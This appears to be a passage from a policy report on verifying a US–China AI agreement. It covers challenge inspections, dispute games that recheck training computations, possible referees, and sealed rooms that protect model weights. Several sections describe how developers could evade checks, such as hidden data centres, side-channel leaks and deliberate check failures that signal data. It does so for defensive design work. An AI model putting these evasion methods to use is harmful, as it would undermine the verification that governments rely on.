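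The convention's clarification procedure could also fill a gap in Cankaya's proposal for escalating steps after a failed check. The developer might first get ten days to explain a mismatch. If the explanation was inadequate, the developer would have to join a dispute game, and inspectors would enter the building only if the game left serious doubts. Article IX also lets a state skip the early steps. An AI agreement would need the same option for cases where waiting could let somebody destroy the evidence.

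### Computations that nobody recorded

The precedent is weaker for hidden data centres. North Korea's undeclared work left traces of plutonium that inspectors could analyse years later, but a chip keeps no comparable trace of a finished training run. Any evidence has to come from saved data, and a developer that kept its checkpoints encrypted could make them unreadable in less than a second by deleting the key.

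Five days' delay would therefore be far too long. Even watching the exits would achieve little, because the Chemical Weapons Convention does not let inspectors search people or their private cars as they leave. The workshop noted that staff could drive away with incriminating documents. The weights of Meta's model, at 810 gigabytes, would fit on a pocket-sized drive.

Managed access would also have to change. The convention lets a state log off its computers and cover them, which makes sense if inspectors are looking for nerve gas. In a data centre, doing so would hide what they came to inspect. The OPCW's experience is of limited help here, since at the time of the 2002 workshop it did not recruit experts in forensic computing.

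An agreement could avoid much of this problem by making undeclared chips a violation. Inspectors would then only have to find the chips, not prove what the chips had computed. Chips are harder to remove than data, and the power lines and cooling equipment would probably remain even if a lorry took the servers away. But under the convention's timetable, inspectors can arrive up to 48 hours after the state receives notice, which could give lorries time to leave. Inspectors already living in the country could reach a site much sooner.

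### Challenge rights in draft AI agreements

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for runs above 10^22. American and Chinese inspectors would be at the training site, and either side could withhold approval. The developer would have to show them its code and data, but they couldn't take any data away.

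Regular supervision would therefore cover declared training, and challenge inspections would help find undeclared chips. The draft forbids clusters more powerful than 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. At the rate that Meta's chips sustained, 16 chips would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A hidden site with 160 chips, or 20 ordinary servers, would take six months, so inspectors would have to look for very small sites.

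The low limit also makes delays more dangerous. In the five days that the chemical convention allows between notice and entry, a hidden site with 5,000 chips could perform 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, almost as much as the draft permits for an entire training run.

Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on Part X of the chemical convention, but Article III of their draft uses a very different decision rule. Inspections need the approval of an executive council, whose first members are the United States and China and which needs consensus for every proactive decision. Read on its own, this rule would let either country veto the other's request to inspect a site on its territory. The chemical convention excludes both the accuser and the accused from the vote, but on a two-member council that would leave nobody to vote. An automatic right to a fixed number of inspections would make more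 sense, though the two governments would have to agree on that number, which Kennedy and Khrushchev failed to do.

The draft is meant to cover Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, without settling its legal status. Taiwan already accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, under which Taiwan would accept routine and challenge inspections.

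Daley sketches a less restrictive agreement between the United States and China. Each would declare in advance any training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it, but neither would have to stay below a limit. A jointly run secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and request managed access when the evidence suggested a violation. As with the IAEA's special inspections, neither government would have to accuse the other, though joint control of the secretariat could still produce a deadlock.

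He also warns that better tools for analysing the evidence could make access harder to negotiate. An AI system that detects more violations in a set of records can probably also infer more secrets from them. This matters for proposals that let verifiers recheck old traffic with newer software. A state that accepts a challenge right today can't know how much verifiers could learn from the same records in five years, so it may insist on keeping the analysis inside the sealed room.

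In Daley's agreement, the two sides would decide beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what happens after one. Trapp explains that the Chemical Weapons Convention does not rank violations by severity, and states decide case by case how to respond. That may work for challenge inspections, which nobody uses, but an AI agreement with thousands of checks a day would need a rule to distinguish honest technical failures from serious breaches such as a hidden data centre.

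## Who would referee a dispute between rival states

A dispute over AI work needs a technical referee and a political referee. The technical referee repeats the disputed operation to find out whose result is wrong. The political referee decides whether the wrong result was an honest fault or a serious breach, whether a missed deadline or a refusal counts as cheating, and what happens next.

### What the dispute game leaves to each referee

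The dispute game leaves the technical referee very little to compute. In the example of Meta's model, the の referee would do about 33,000 multiplications and additions on 131 kilobytes of data. Once the American and Chinese governments knew how the original chip rounds, each could repeat that calculation on a machine it had built and guarded itself, so neither would have to trust the other's computer. A government could still lie about the answer, but any laboratory that received the data could expose the lie within minutes.

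Since the ruling shows whose result is wrong but not why, the political referee still has to find the cause.

The game also stalls if one side stops playing. In commercial protocols, a side that doesn't respond in time loses, but states could abuse that rule. A state could cut its rival's cables or attack its storage system an hour before a deadline and then claim to have won. Somebody has to judge whether the outage was genuine. The accused state might also refuse to produce a requested record on the grounds that it concerns a military system, and no calculation can show whether that is an excuse.

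### From a failed check to a finding

Cankaya's attribution problem is that a failed hash check looks the same whether a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory, the checking software gave the wrong result in an unusual case, or the developer cheated.

Investigators can often tell a faulty chip, a software bug and cheating apart by looking beyond the one disputed record. A faulty chip will probably fail again when somebody tests it, and it will have spoiled work for every customer it served. A software bug affects all the jobs that used the same version. Cheating should produce errors that help the cheat. A careful cheat would try to imitate a fault, perhaps by running hidden work on chips with a history of breakdowns, so investigators would need to test the chip themselves.

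Each of these steps requires the accused state to disclose more. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives it 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Harack and colleagues suggest calling in human assessors when automated checks can't resolve a case. The ladder below combines these ideas with the dispute game. The deadlines after the fifth day are illustrative.

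| Latest day | Step | What the accused state discloses | What the step can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Second rerun on other machines | Nothing new | Whether the verifier's machine failed |
| 5 | Written explanation | Maintenance logs and software versions | Whether a known bug explains the failure |
| 15 | Dispute game | Hashes, then one operator | Where the two results diverge |
| 30 | Chip test and larger sample | The chip and other records of its work | Whether the error recurs and whom it helps |
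| 60 | Human assessors | The full record, in a closed facility | Whether the record looks like honest work |
| 90 | Inspectors and interviews | Staff, messages and work logs | What the developer intended |

In Harack and colleagues' design, the assessors work in a data centre that both governments monitor, and the accused state must agree to what they may see. They can send out only one bit per judgment, compliant or not, possibly by raising a flag that both sides can see from far outside the building. Assessors will remember what they saw, so they might have to accept a ban on working for any government or major AI company for some years. For the most sensitive cases, Harack and colleagues consider having assessors live in isolation for years. They think this would be unworkable in most situations, but that some people might accept it to save an important agreement.

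The last step is included because rerunning a computation reveals little about intent. A message telling engineers to mislabel a job would be much stronger evidence. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside AI companies from the start, with read-only access to messages and work logs. This would be a large concession as a permanent arrangement, but inspections used only as the last stage of a dispute could be limited to one case.

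The ladder also has to end, or a developer could keep offering new explanations. The agreement should state what happens if nobody has established the cause of a failure by day 90. Counting all unexplained failures as faults would give a cheat a reason to destroy evidence, but counting them all as breaches would punish honest developers for bad luck. A compromise would be to count them against a yearly allowance and treat them as a breach only if they exceed it.

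### How many false alarms an agreement could bear

In the earlier example, 3,000 checks a day make about 1.1 million a year. If one honest record in 10,000 fails its check, the verifier gets about 110 false alarms a year, far too many for diplomats to handle one by one. But suppose each of the first three steps of the ladder clears nine out of ten honest failures. The number of false cases that get past them is

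1.1 million × 1/10,000 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 ≈ 0.11 a year

or about one every nine years. If one honest record in 1,000 failed, there would be about one a year. That is probably close to the limit, since governments have sometimes argued over a single suspected violation for years. The estimate also assumes that each step catches what the previous ones missed. A bug that nobody knows about could survive all three.

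The verifier can also track the total number of failed checks. In a month with 90,000 checks, a fault rate of one in 10,000 produces nine failures on average. If faults are independent, an honest developer would have 20 or more failures in a month only about once in 80 years, so 20 seems a reasonable threshold for alarm. A developer that falsified 0.1% of its records would average 99 failures a month and exceed the threshold in the first month.

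A developer that falsified 0.01% of its replies would average 18 failures a month and would stay below the threshold about two months out of three. For the fleet that answers 17 billion requests a day, that is 1.7 million false replies daily. Any threshold that allows for honest faults therefore also leaves room for cheating, unless investigators follow up some failures in months when the total looks normal. Real faults also come in clusters, such as when a batch of chips is defective. The parties would need a trial period to learn how often honest records fail before they attached penalties to the number of failures.

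### Three disputes without an accepted judge

In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, because one inland could help guide interceptor missiles. The Krasnoyarsk radar was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Soviet territory. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking satellites, which the treaty permitted.

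Officials from the two countries discussed such questions in private in the Standing Consultative Commission, which could decide nothing unless both sides agreed. They agreed on where the radar was but not on what it was for, and the commission never resolved the dispute. In 1987 the Soviet Union let a group of American congressmen visit the site. Two years later the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty, and his government agreed to dismantle it. By then the Soviet Union wanted better relations with the United States, which probably mattered more than any new evidence.

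The closest AI equivalent to the radar dispute would be a disagreement over whether a correctly recorded job was safety research or capabilities research, which no rerun can settle. Six years of argument were tolerable because the radar was still unfinished, but a training run can finish within weeks.

The second dispute was about a missile's range. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of having tested one, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia replied that this missile could fly no more than 480 kilometres. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, and the two governments had no shared record of the test flights. The United States relied on intelligence that it would not publish in full. In January 2019 Russia showed the missile's launcher and container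 to journalists and foreign officers, but they could not determine the missile's range by looking at its container.

The treaty's commission met in 2016 and 2017 without settling the question, while Russia in turn accused the United States over its launchers in Romania. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August.

A dispute game would be most useful between rival states. Under START I, a treaty on long-range missiles, the two countries exchanged the measurements that missiles radioed back during test flights. Scher and colleagues consider this a particularly relevant precedent for AI. Hashes collected during a training run would likewise give both sides a record made before the dispute. If a developer claimed to have used 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP when the limit was 10^25, the parties could recount the operations.

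Whoever refereed the dispute would still have to check that they had the right run. According to the American director of national intelligence, Russia flew the 9M729 missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then less than 500 from a mobile one. A developer could similarly submit a small run for checking and leave out the large one.

A state can agree to an investigator and later block the renewal of its mandate, as Russia did in the dispute over chemical attacks in Syria. From 2014 an OPCW fact-finding mission could establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but its mandate did not let it say who had used them. In 2015 the UN Security Council, including Russia, voted unanimously to create a joint UN–OPCW investigation that could identify those responsible. In the autumn of 2017 the investigators blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan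 Shaykhun. During the same weeks Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the extension of their mandate three times, and the investigation closed.

In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify attackers itself. In its first report, the new team blamed the Syrian air force for three more attacks, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. Syria and Russia rejected both the findings and the team's right to make them.

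The mission with the narrower technical mandate outlasted the one that assigned blame. An AI agreement could avoid part of this problem by giving its investigators a permanent mandate. A majority vote in 2018 got around the veto, but the states that lost never accepted the new body that would assign blame. The OPCW could continue without Syria's consent, whereas an agreement between the United States and China would collapse if either country left.

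### Bodies that could decide

| Body | Who appoints it | Who can block it | What it may see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral commission | Each government names its half | Either government | Whatever each government chooses to show |
| Agency with a governing council | Member states | A majority or large minority of the council, and any veto holder at the Security Council | Declared sites and samples |
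| Court or arbitrators | UN members or the parties | Either state, by refusing to take part or to comply | Evidence the parties submit |
| Neutral states | Both sides, or half by each | Either side, or an even split among the neutrals | Records in a jointly monitored facility |
| Jointly built machine | Both sides build and inspect it | Either side, by withholding data | Everything, but it releases only a verdict |
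| Public ledger | Nobody | Whoever controls most of the computers that run it | Everything posted to it, as can everyone else |

A bilateral commission is the easiest of these to set up, and it suits most mismatches, which will be faults that both sides want to explain. It is weak in the rare serious case because the accused state must agree to any finding.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the same weakness. Its penalties for violations, from extra monitoring to sanctions, require a finding by the two-member executive council, so either country can block a finding against itself. The draft also lets a state take "protective actions", including sabotage and military strikes, against a rival if there is "credible evidence" that the rival is violating the agreement and aiming at superintelligence. These actions are meant as a last resort and the council reviews them afterwards,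 but the country that carried one out could block a finding that it was unjustified.

Agencies with larger councils can reach a finding over the objections of the accused. In February 2006 the IAEA's 35-member board voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. But if the accused were the United States or China, it could veto any action there. *Local detours on a narrow path* describes how IAEA inspectors work in China alongside two Chinese nuclear bodies, and suggests this as a possible model for AI. The precedent is limited because China, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, chose which facilities to offer for inspection.

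Courts look less promising, since both countries have rejected major judgments. The United States withdrew partway through Nicaragua's case against it at the International Court of Justice and did not comply with the 1986 ruling. China took no part in the Philippines' arbitration case over the South China Sea and rejected the 2016 award. The arbitration took three and a half years, so a similar tribunal would rule long after a training run had ended.

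Neutral states would help more with the technical job. Harack and colleagues suggest that the devices fingerprinting a data centre's traffic could work in sets of three, one from each side and one from a credible third party, and automatically alert everyone if their fingerprints differed. States find it harder to stay neutral when they have to decide who is to blame. After the Korean War, the American-led side nominated Sweden and Switzerland to supervise the armistice, and the Chinese and North Korean side nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. The four often split evenly, and their inspections in the ports ended in 1956. An odd number of members would prevent ties, but the two sides would have to agree on the last one.

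It would be hard to build a machine referee that both states trust. Researchers in nuclear arms control have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a treaty could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. For technical rulings, two separate machines that check each other are more realistic, as in the sealed room described earlier. A public ledger such as a blockchain can also run a program that holds both parties' deposits, checks the disputed operation and pays the winner. But the data it checked would become public, and a state with enough at stake would forfeit the deposit. The ledger may be most useful for recording hashes and the times of replies, which would prevent arguments about who missed a deadline.

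None of these bodies can compel a great power, but the rules can determine what happens when the members fail to agree. In the World Trade Organization, a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Both the United States and China have lost cases under this rule and changed policies as a result. But the United States still obstructed the process by blocking new appointments to the appeals body, which by December 2019 had too few judges to hear cases.

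An AI agreement could apply the same reversed rule to automatic consequences. If a failure remained unexplained at the end of the ladder, the number of daily checks could double unless both governments decided otherwise. After a serious breach, the other side could be released from a matching limit. The political referee would then have fewer decisions to make, and the accused could block fewer of them. Each government would still have to decide whether to stay in the agreement.

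### What Chinese and American writers might accept

The most direct evidence on what both sides might accept is a joint paper by a twelve-member team, including Wang Dong and Zhang Xueyu of Peking University, that the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how the two countries could turn goals for AI governance into concrete, checkable claims. It discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and how the countries could develop verification tools that both would trust.

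Dispute games would draw on all three approaches, because they need infrastructure to record the work, a procedure that proves where two results diverge, and an overseer to decide what follows. Shih and colleagues think that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing, as well as talks with public authorities and industry. Joint development would be particularly useful for the technical referee, because a government that had helped design the test would find it harder to dismiss the result.

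*全球人工智能治理的中国愿景* ("China's vision for global AI governance"), an earlier paper by two of the Chinese authors (Wang and Zhang, 2025), presents their government's approach as favouring consultation over technological confrontation and common security over control by one side. That seems easier to reconcile with a bilateral commission than with a council that could outvote China. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026), a commentary from Tsinghua University, calls for tamper-evident records, third-party tests and cryptographic proofs that outsiders can check. All of these would help a technical referee without requiring China to accept a foreign judge.

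Some scientists from both countries have gone further in a statement from a 2024 meeting in Venice, published in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. It calls for an international body that could in time set standards for verification. States could enforce the standards among themselves, for example by making access to their markets depend on compliance. A finding of noncompliance would then have consequences without the Security Council, though the United States and China already restrict trade with each other for many other reasons.

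American analysts mostly expect less. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thinks that binding, enforceable agreements are probably out of reach for now and recommends that the two countries work on safety in parallel. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the official talks to remain a modest exchange of technical practices and not become arms control negotiations. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, argued before the May 2026 summit that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith and that the United States should combine a narrow dialogue with maximum pressure through export controls, which would mean postponing any referee.

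IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use the talks to prepare verification measures jointly with China. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing forum that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. They conclude from past dialogues that such forums last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. A forum that spent its first years explaining failed hash checks from a small pilot could meet those conditions. It would also produce data on accidental faults, which any later agreement would need.

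*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the US and Chinese governments agreed in September to continue their talks and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. This is a smaller first step, since a notification doesn't require anyone to rule on who is right.

Even a modest commission would need experts who can interpret a disputed record and officials who can make commitments for their government. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says neither country yet has a body that combines technical evaluation with political authority. MacCarthy and Schonander want each delegation to pair senior officials with technical experts, and they cite a 2024 meeting in Geneva that stalled. If each government created a domestic body with both, the two could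 exchange test cases long before they agreed on any limit.

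## Protecting weights, data and algorithmic secrets during a rerun

Whichever body settles an AI dispute, someone has to examine evidence that includes some of the developer's most valuable secrets. A referee may need only two short lists of numbers, but a challenger that reruns the work needs the program, the data and the starting weights. Whether a developer can accept a rerun therefore depends mostly on where the challenger's computer is and what information can leave it.

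### What each stage reveals

Arun and colleagues assume that the referee already has the model's graph, starting weights and training data. A rival state's referee would have none of these, and the developer would want to withhold them. The developer could instead give the referee Merkle roots for all three before training and later reveal only the disputed piece. For Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, the stages would reveal roughly the following.

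| Stage | What the developer hands over | What an outsider could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the training step | 100 hashes per round | Almost nothing beyond the length of the run |
| Finding the operator | One hash per operator in the step | How many operators a step has |
| Opening the operator | Its type, its connections, hashes of its inputs and outputs | A fragment of the model's design |
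| Repeating the operator | Its inputs, with up to 872 million weights | A whole matrix from one layer |
| Repeating a single sum | 131 kilobytes | 16,384 weights and as many intermediate results |
| The challenger's rerun | Program, data and a full set of weights | Everything |

Without the random string described in the first section, a rival could use the hashes to test which public files the developer had trained on. The challenger's computer needs the same string for honest hashes to match, so the string has to stay secret too.

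Narrowing the dispute to a single sum protects the weights well, since a rival would need to open about 25 million sums to collect all 405 billion weights. It protects the model's design much less, because Meta's model repeats the same kind of layer 126 times. If a layer has 15 operators, 15 openings could reveal how all the layers work. A challenger's computer that has done the rerun can also choose what the referee sees by submitting a false hash at the operator it wants opened. A yearly quota of disputes would therefore protect weights but not algorithms, and even the small amount of evidence the referee sees should stay in a closed room.

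### How fast secrets can leak

No room is perfectly sealed, because a computer inside can send out data through side channels such as radio waves, noise or tiny changes in the power it draws. The time needed to leak a secret is its size in bits divided by the rate of the leak. A model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each has 8 × 10^12 bits, so leaking it at one kilobit (1,000 bits) a second would take 8 × 10^9 seconds, or about 250 years.

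| Secret | Size in bits | Time at 1 kilobit a second |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a trillion-parameter model, 8 bits each | 8 × 10^12 | 250 years |
| A customer's conversation of 100,000 tokens | 3.2 million | 53 minutes |
| A page of text | 24,000 | 24 seconds |
| An algorithmic idea in ten lines of code | 4,000 | 4 seconds |
| An encryption key | 256 | A quarter of a second |

Weights are so large that slowing a leak is enough to protect them. Even if a thief could compress them a hundredfold, extracting them would take two and a half years, and by then the model would probably be out of date. But leaking any amount of customers' data can do harm, because one sentence can contain a diagnosis or the name of an informant.

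Algorithmic ideas are the hardest to protect. A company may have spent years finding a better way to train a model, but a competent rival could rebuild it from a few lines. Encryption keys are even shorter, and a rival that already has an encrypted copy of the weights would need only a 256-bit key to read them. This is a good reason for the rule in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* that confidential data never leaves the monitored building, even in encrypted form.

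The figure of one kilobit a second comes from work on whole data centres. The overview draws on MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) and concludes that holding leaks below kilobits per second is much more achievable than stopping them completely. Radio and power lines are the channels with the most capacity, and inspectors could jam or filter them. But that limit is meant to stop a developer from smuggling the results of hidden work past the network taps. In the rerun room, the danger is a leak to the verifier, and the overview warns that even a single-digit number of bits could matter. Security can be much stricter in this room because it may hold as few as three racks.

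### The sealed room in detail

The overview's sealed room is in the developer's building and holds computers for the developer, the verifier and a third party. Each party's small cluster sits behind its own air gap, meaning it has no network connections except a few controlled links.

The verifier's challenge enters through a one-way link. The sending device has a laser but no light sensor, and the receiving device has a sensor but no laser, so light can only travel inward. The developer can also watch the fibre for light travelling outward.

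Optical splitters then copy the challenge and the developer's data to all three clusters. The simplest kind of splitter is two strands of glass fibre fused together, with no electronics where anyone could hide something. Both sides can inspect it under a microscope, or remove it without warning and send it to a laboratory.

In each cluster, a fast machine with ordinary AI chips does the rerun. It never receives the developer's claimed output, which stays on a small, simple computer that compares it with the rerun's result.

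The clusters then compare verdicts, and nothing leaves unless they agree. The message goes out through a relay the developer controls. The relay turns the light into an electrical signal and back into new light, which removes anything the verifier's machine may have hidden in the shape of the pulses. It can also delay the message by a random amount, so the timing carries no information. The verifier doesn't trust the relay, so another splitter returns a copy of the outgoing message to the verifier's machine, which checks that nobody has altered it. If the clusters found no problem, the message contains only the hashes the verifier had challenged, which it already knew.

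This arrangement avoids the need for a chip that both sides trust, which would be very hard to produce. The overview cites researchers who sabotaged a chip without adding any circuits, by changing the distribution of impurities in its silicon. The change was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. In the sealed room, the verifier relies on its own computer for a true verdict, and the developer relies on its own computer to stop anything else from getting out. If the verifier's machine adds a secret to its output, the outputs differ and the room releases nothing. The developer's machine can block the verdict to hide a violation, but it can't make the verifier's machine report a pass. Both sides have to trust only the glass parts, the walls and the guards. Cankaya and colleagues use the same principle for their network taps.

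There is some evidence that a small device can check a complicated one. The overview describes TrustGuard, in which a simple "sentry" repeats an untrusted processor's arithmetic before letting any output through. Its developers built a prototype sentry from only 3,543 lines of hardware code. But TrustGuard relies on one sentry that its user trusts, and nobody has tested the full arrangement, with rival machines, against a state's hackers.

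### Ways around the cross-check

A rigged machine can leak information by failing checks on purpose. The overview counts each deliberate fault as one bit, but a fault can convey more than that because the machine can also choose when to fail. The agreed limit on such faults would therefore have to be strict. If the machine fails one check out of 3,000 each day, which one it fails conveys log₂ 3,000, or about 11.6 bits. At that rate, the ten-line idea would leak in less than a year and the encryption key in about three weeks. The relay could instead release one combined result a day, showing outsiders only whether any check had failed, which would reduce the leak to one bit a day. The idea would then take 11 years to leak, and the developer could change its keys long before a rival had collected all 256 bits.

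The cross-check also can't detect a question whose answer would reveal a secret. Suppose the verifier's screening program reports a violation whenever a certain rare pattern appears in the weights. Both sides' computers will run the program correctly and agree on the answer, so both sides will approve its release even though it reveals whether the weights contain that pattern. Harack and colleagues describe a similar risk with data on electricity grids, where a verifier could design its questions so that the answers revealed the grid's layout.

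The developer therefore has to read every program before it runs, and the simple computers can reject any program that both sides haven't signed. But by reading the verifier's tests, the developer can learn how to get around them. Rechecking old records with new software is one of the design's main attractions, and the verifier can do it only if the developer approves that software.

Some people who work on verification expect algorithmic secrets and customers' data to leak from any rerun on hardware that the verifier trusts. Cankaya, who wrote the overview, doesn't claim to have ruled this out. He writes that there is practically no tolerance for leaks to the verifier, and leaves open how to install and power the machines securely. An attacker could also practise on a copy of the room for years before attacking the real one.

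The risk of a leak also grows with the number of rooms. If each room had a 1% chance of a serious leak in a year, 50 rooms would have about a 40% chance of at least one. Fewer, shared rooms would be easier to guard, but developers would have to move their data between buildings. The overview leaves this choice open.

The sealed room looks like a strong defence for weights, even if it is far from perfect. To trust it with short algorithmic secrets, a developer would have to believe that it would leak almost nothing for years, and no published test comes close to showing that.

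### A data centre under joint control

Harack and colleagues propose doing the checks in what they call a neutral mutually verified data center. Both sides would build, inspect and guard it together, preferably in a country that isn't closely aligned with either. Nothing would go in or out unless both agreed. The developer would send its data there in encrypted form, and the verifier would send its tests. The center would run the tests, give both sides the results and then delete the data.

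The host government could still seize the building by force, so each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy every device in it that can store data, without asking the other. Using several centres in different countries would also make it harder for any one host to extract concessions by threatening to close the one it hosts.

This plan protects the verifier's secrets better than a room in the developer's building does. The verifier may have tests that it wants to hide from the developer, and it would probably not want to keep them on a rival's territory. But the developer has to send its weights abroad, where encryption protects them only while the key stays secret. One option from Harack and colleagues is to encrypt the data with two keys, one from each side, so that neither side can read it alone and a thief would have to steal both keys.

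The plan also requires more trust in chips because it relies on confidential computing, a feature of some recent AI chips that shields data from the machine's operator and certifies which code is running. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments, let alone their own. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) is also unsure whether the security assumptions behind such hardware are acceptable.

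Harack and colleagues think construction could start immediately, but they see the main technical obstacles as security problems with no publicly known robust solution. An air gap would help keep secrets in, but would also make it harder for the two governments to monitor the centre from outside, because monitoring requires some information to leave.

The sealed room seems better for routine checks, since developers are more likely to accept a rerun on their own premises. The neutral centre would suit the few disputes that need secret tests or human assessors. Microsoft and Huawei set a commercial precedent for this kind of access by letting governments examine their source code in tightly controlled facilities. But both companies wanted to sell to those governments, and a frontier developer would have no such reason to open its code to a rival state.

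### Information barriers for nuclear warheads

Nuclear arms control faced the same conflict between proof and secrecy. According to *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, past treaties focused on the missiles and bombers that carry warheads because there was no reliable way to verify that a state had dismantled the warheads themselves. Inspectors could identify a warhead by the radiation from its plutonium or uranium, but detailed measurements would also reveal its design.

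Since the early 1990s researchers have tried to solve this with information barriers. As *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* explains, such a device takes the sensitive measurement, analyses it and displays only a pass or a fail. The host must be sure that the device leaks nothing else, and the inspector must be sure that the result is genuine. The paper's two examples are CIVET, which ran jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides could inspect, and TRIS, which used custom hardware for a single operation.

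Proving that even a simple device has no hidden functions is difficult. The vintage-electronics project built its prototype around the 6502, a processor from 1975. Nobody designing a chip then would have planted a back door for a warhead inspection decades later. The 6502 also has only about 3,500 transistors to check, compared with 80 billion in an H100. A verifier can't rerun a language model on chips from 1975, so this solution won't work for AI.

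In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that never records the secret. The inspector wants to know whether a warhead is identical to a reference warhead, such as one taken at random from a deployed missile. The test uses detectors made of tubes of gel, in which neutrons leave visible bubbles. Before the test, the host puts a secret number of bubbles in each detector. A neutron beam shines through the warhead onto the detectors and adds more.

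Suppose the beam would create 1,000 bubbles in a detector with nothing in the way, but only 300 in a detector behind one part of the reference warhead. The host preloads the detector behind that part with 700 bubbles. If the warhead is genuine, every detector ends up with 1,000, so the inspector learns nothing about the design. If the warhead is a fake, some of the totals will differ from 1,000.

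Random variation could still reveal the secret. The number of bubbles from the beam varies by about the square root of its average, which is 17 for an average of 300. If the host always preloaded exactly 700 bubbles, the inspector could work back from a variation of 17 to the 300. The host therefore lets the preload vary in the same way, and the total varies by

√(700 + 300) ≈ 32

whatever the design of the warhead.

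The host could also cheat by choosing preloads that fit a fake. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the other one. A set prepared for the fake has an even chance of ending up behind the real warhead, where its totals would be wrong. A host that escaped detection half the time would have a 1/32 chance, or about 3%, of escaping it in all five of five rounds.

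Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, demonstrated the idea experimentally, using detectors without electronics to confirm that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. In the neutron-resonance experiment, a filter hides the design instead. Inspectors measure the object and the filter together, and one or two kilograms of plutonium in the filter would be enough to keep them from learning anything useful about the object alone. Still, *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* noted in 2023 that, after decades of research, no protocol had fully reconciled authentication with secrecy.

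Secret files are easier to compare than warheads. A hash can show that two files are identical without revealing either, while the warhead method needs a neutron beam. But the warhead method only compares objects, whereas a rerun has to compute something new from the secret data. The closest equivalent for AI would be a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct without revealing the data behind it.

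The nuclear precedent supports Cankaya's decision not to wait for a chip that both sides trust. But it also suggests that progress may be slow, since researchers spent thirty years on a device that only had to give a yes-or-no result for one object at a time.

### When a developer refuses

Even if the room is secure, a developer may refuse to put certain records in it. A defence ministry may not let a rival's machine read its prompts, wherever the machine is. A hospital's conversations may fall under privacy laws that the AI company can't waive. The most awkward case is a valuable training method that fits in ten lines, or about 4,000 bits, because nobody can guarantee that so little data won't leak over several years.

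A refusal by itself proves little. Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer is cheating. An honest developer would refuse 1% of challenges to protect real secrets. A cheat would refuse those and a further 1% that would expose false records. After one refusal, the chance that the developer is cheating rises to only

(0.1 × 0.02) ÷ (0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 18%

If honest developers refused only one challenge in 10,000, the same calculation would give 92%. Refusals are informative only if an agreement leaves honest developers very few reasons to refuse.

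One option is to require developers to mark sensitive records when they commit to them, before the draw, and to bar them from refusing a challenge to any others. A cheating developer could then no longer wait to see which of its false records were drawn before claiming they were sensitive. The overview already allows the developer to keep two manifests, a detailed one for the sealed room and a public one with general labels such as "file download", so marking a record wouldn't have to reveal much.

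The exempt share would have to be tiny, though. For the fleet of 100,000 chips in the earlier example, 1% of a year's work is 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the EU's AI Act. Confining exempt work to a separate cluster of fixed size would be safer. A cluster of 500 chips would need about 19 months to reach that threshold.

An agreement could also offer alternatives to a developer that objects to a particular check. The developer might accept a rerun on the third party's machine alone, a human assessor or, if the computation required falls far enough, a zero-knowledge proof. Managed access at chemical plants works similarly: a state that withholds something has to address the suspicion by other means. A developer that is only protecting a legitimate secret should be able to accept at least one alternative, so rejecting them all would be much stronger evidence of cheating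 than objecting to a single check.

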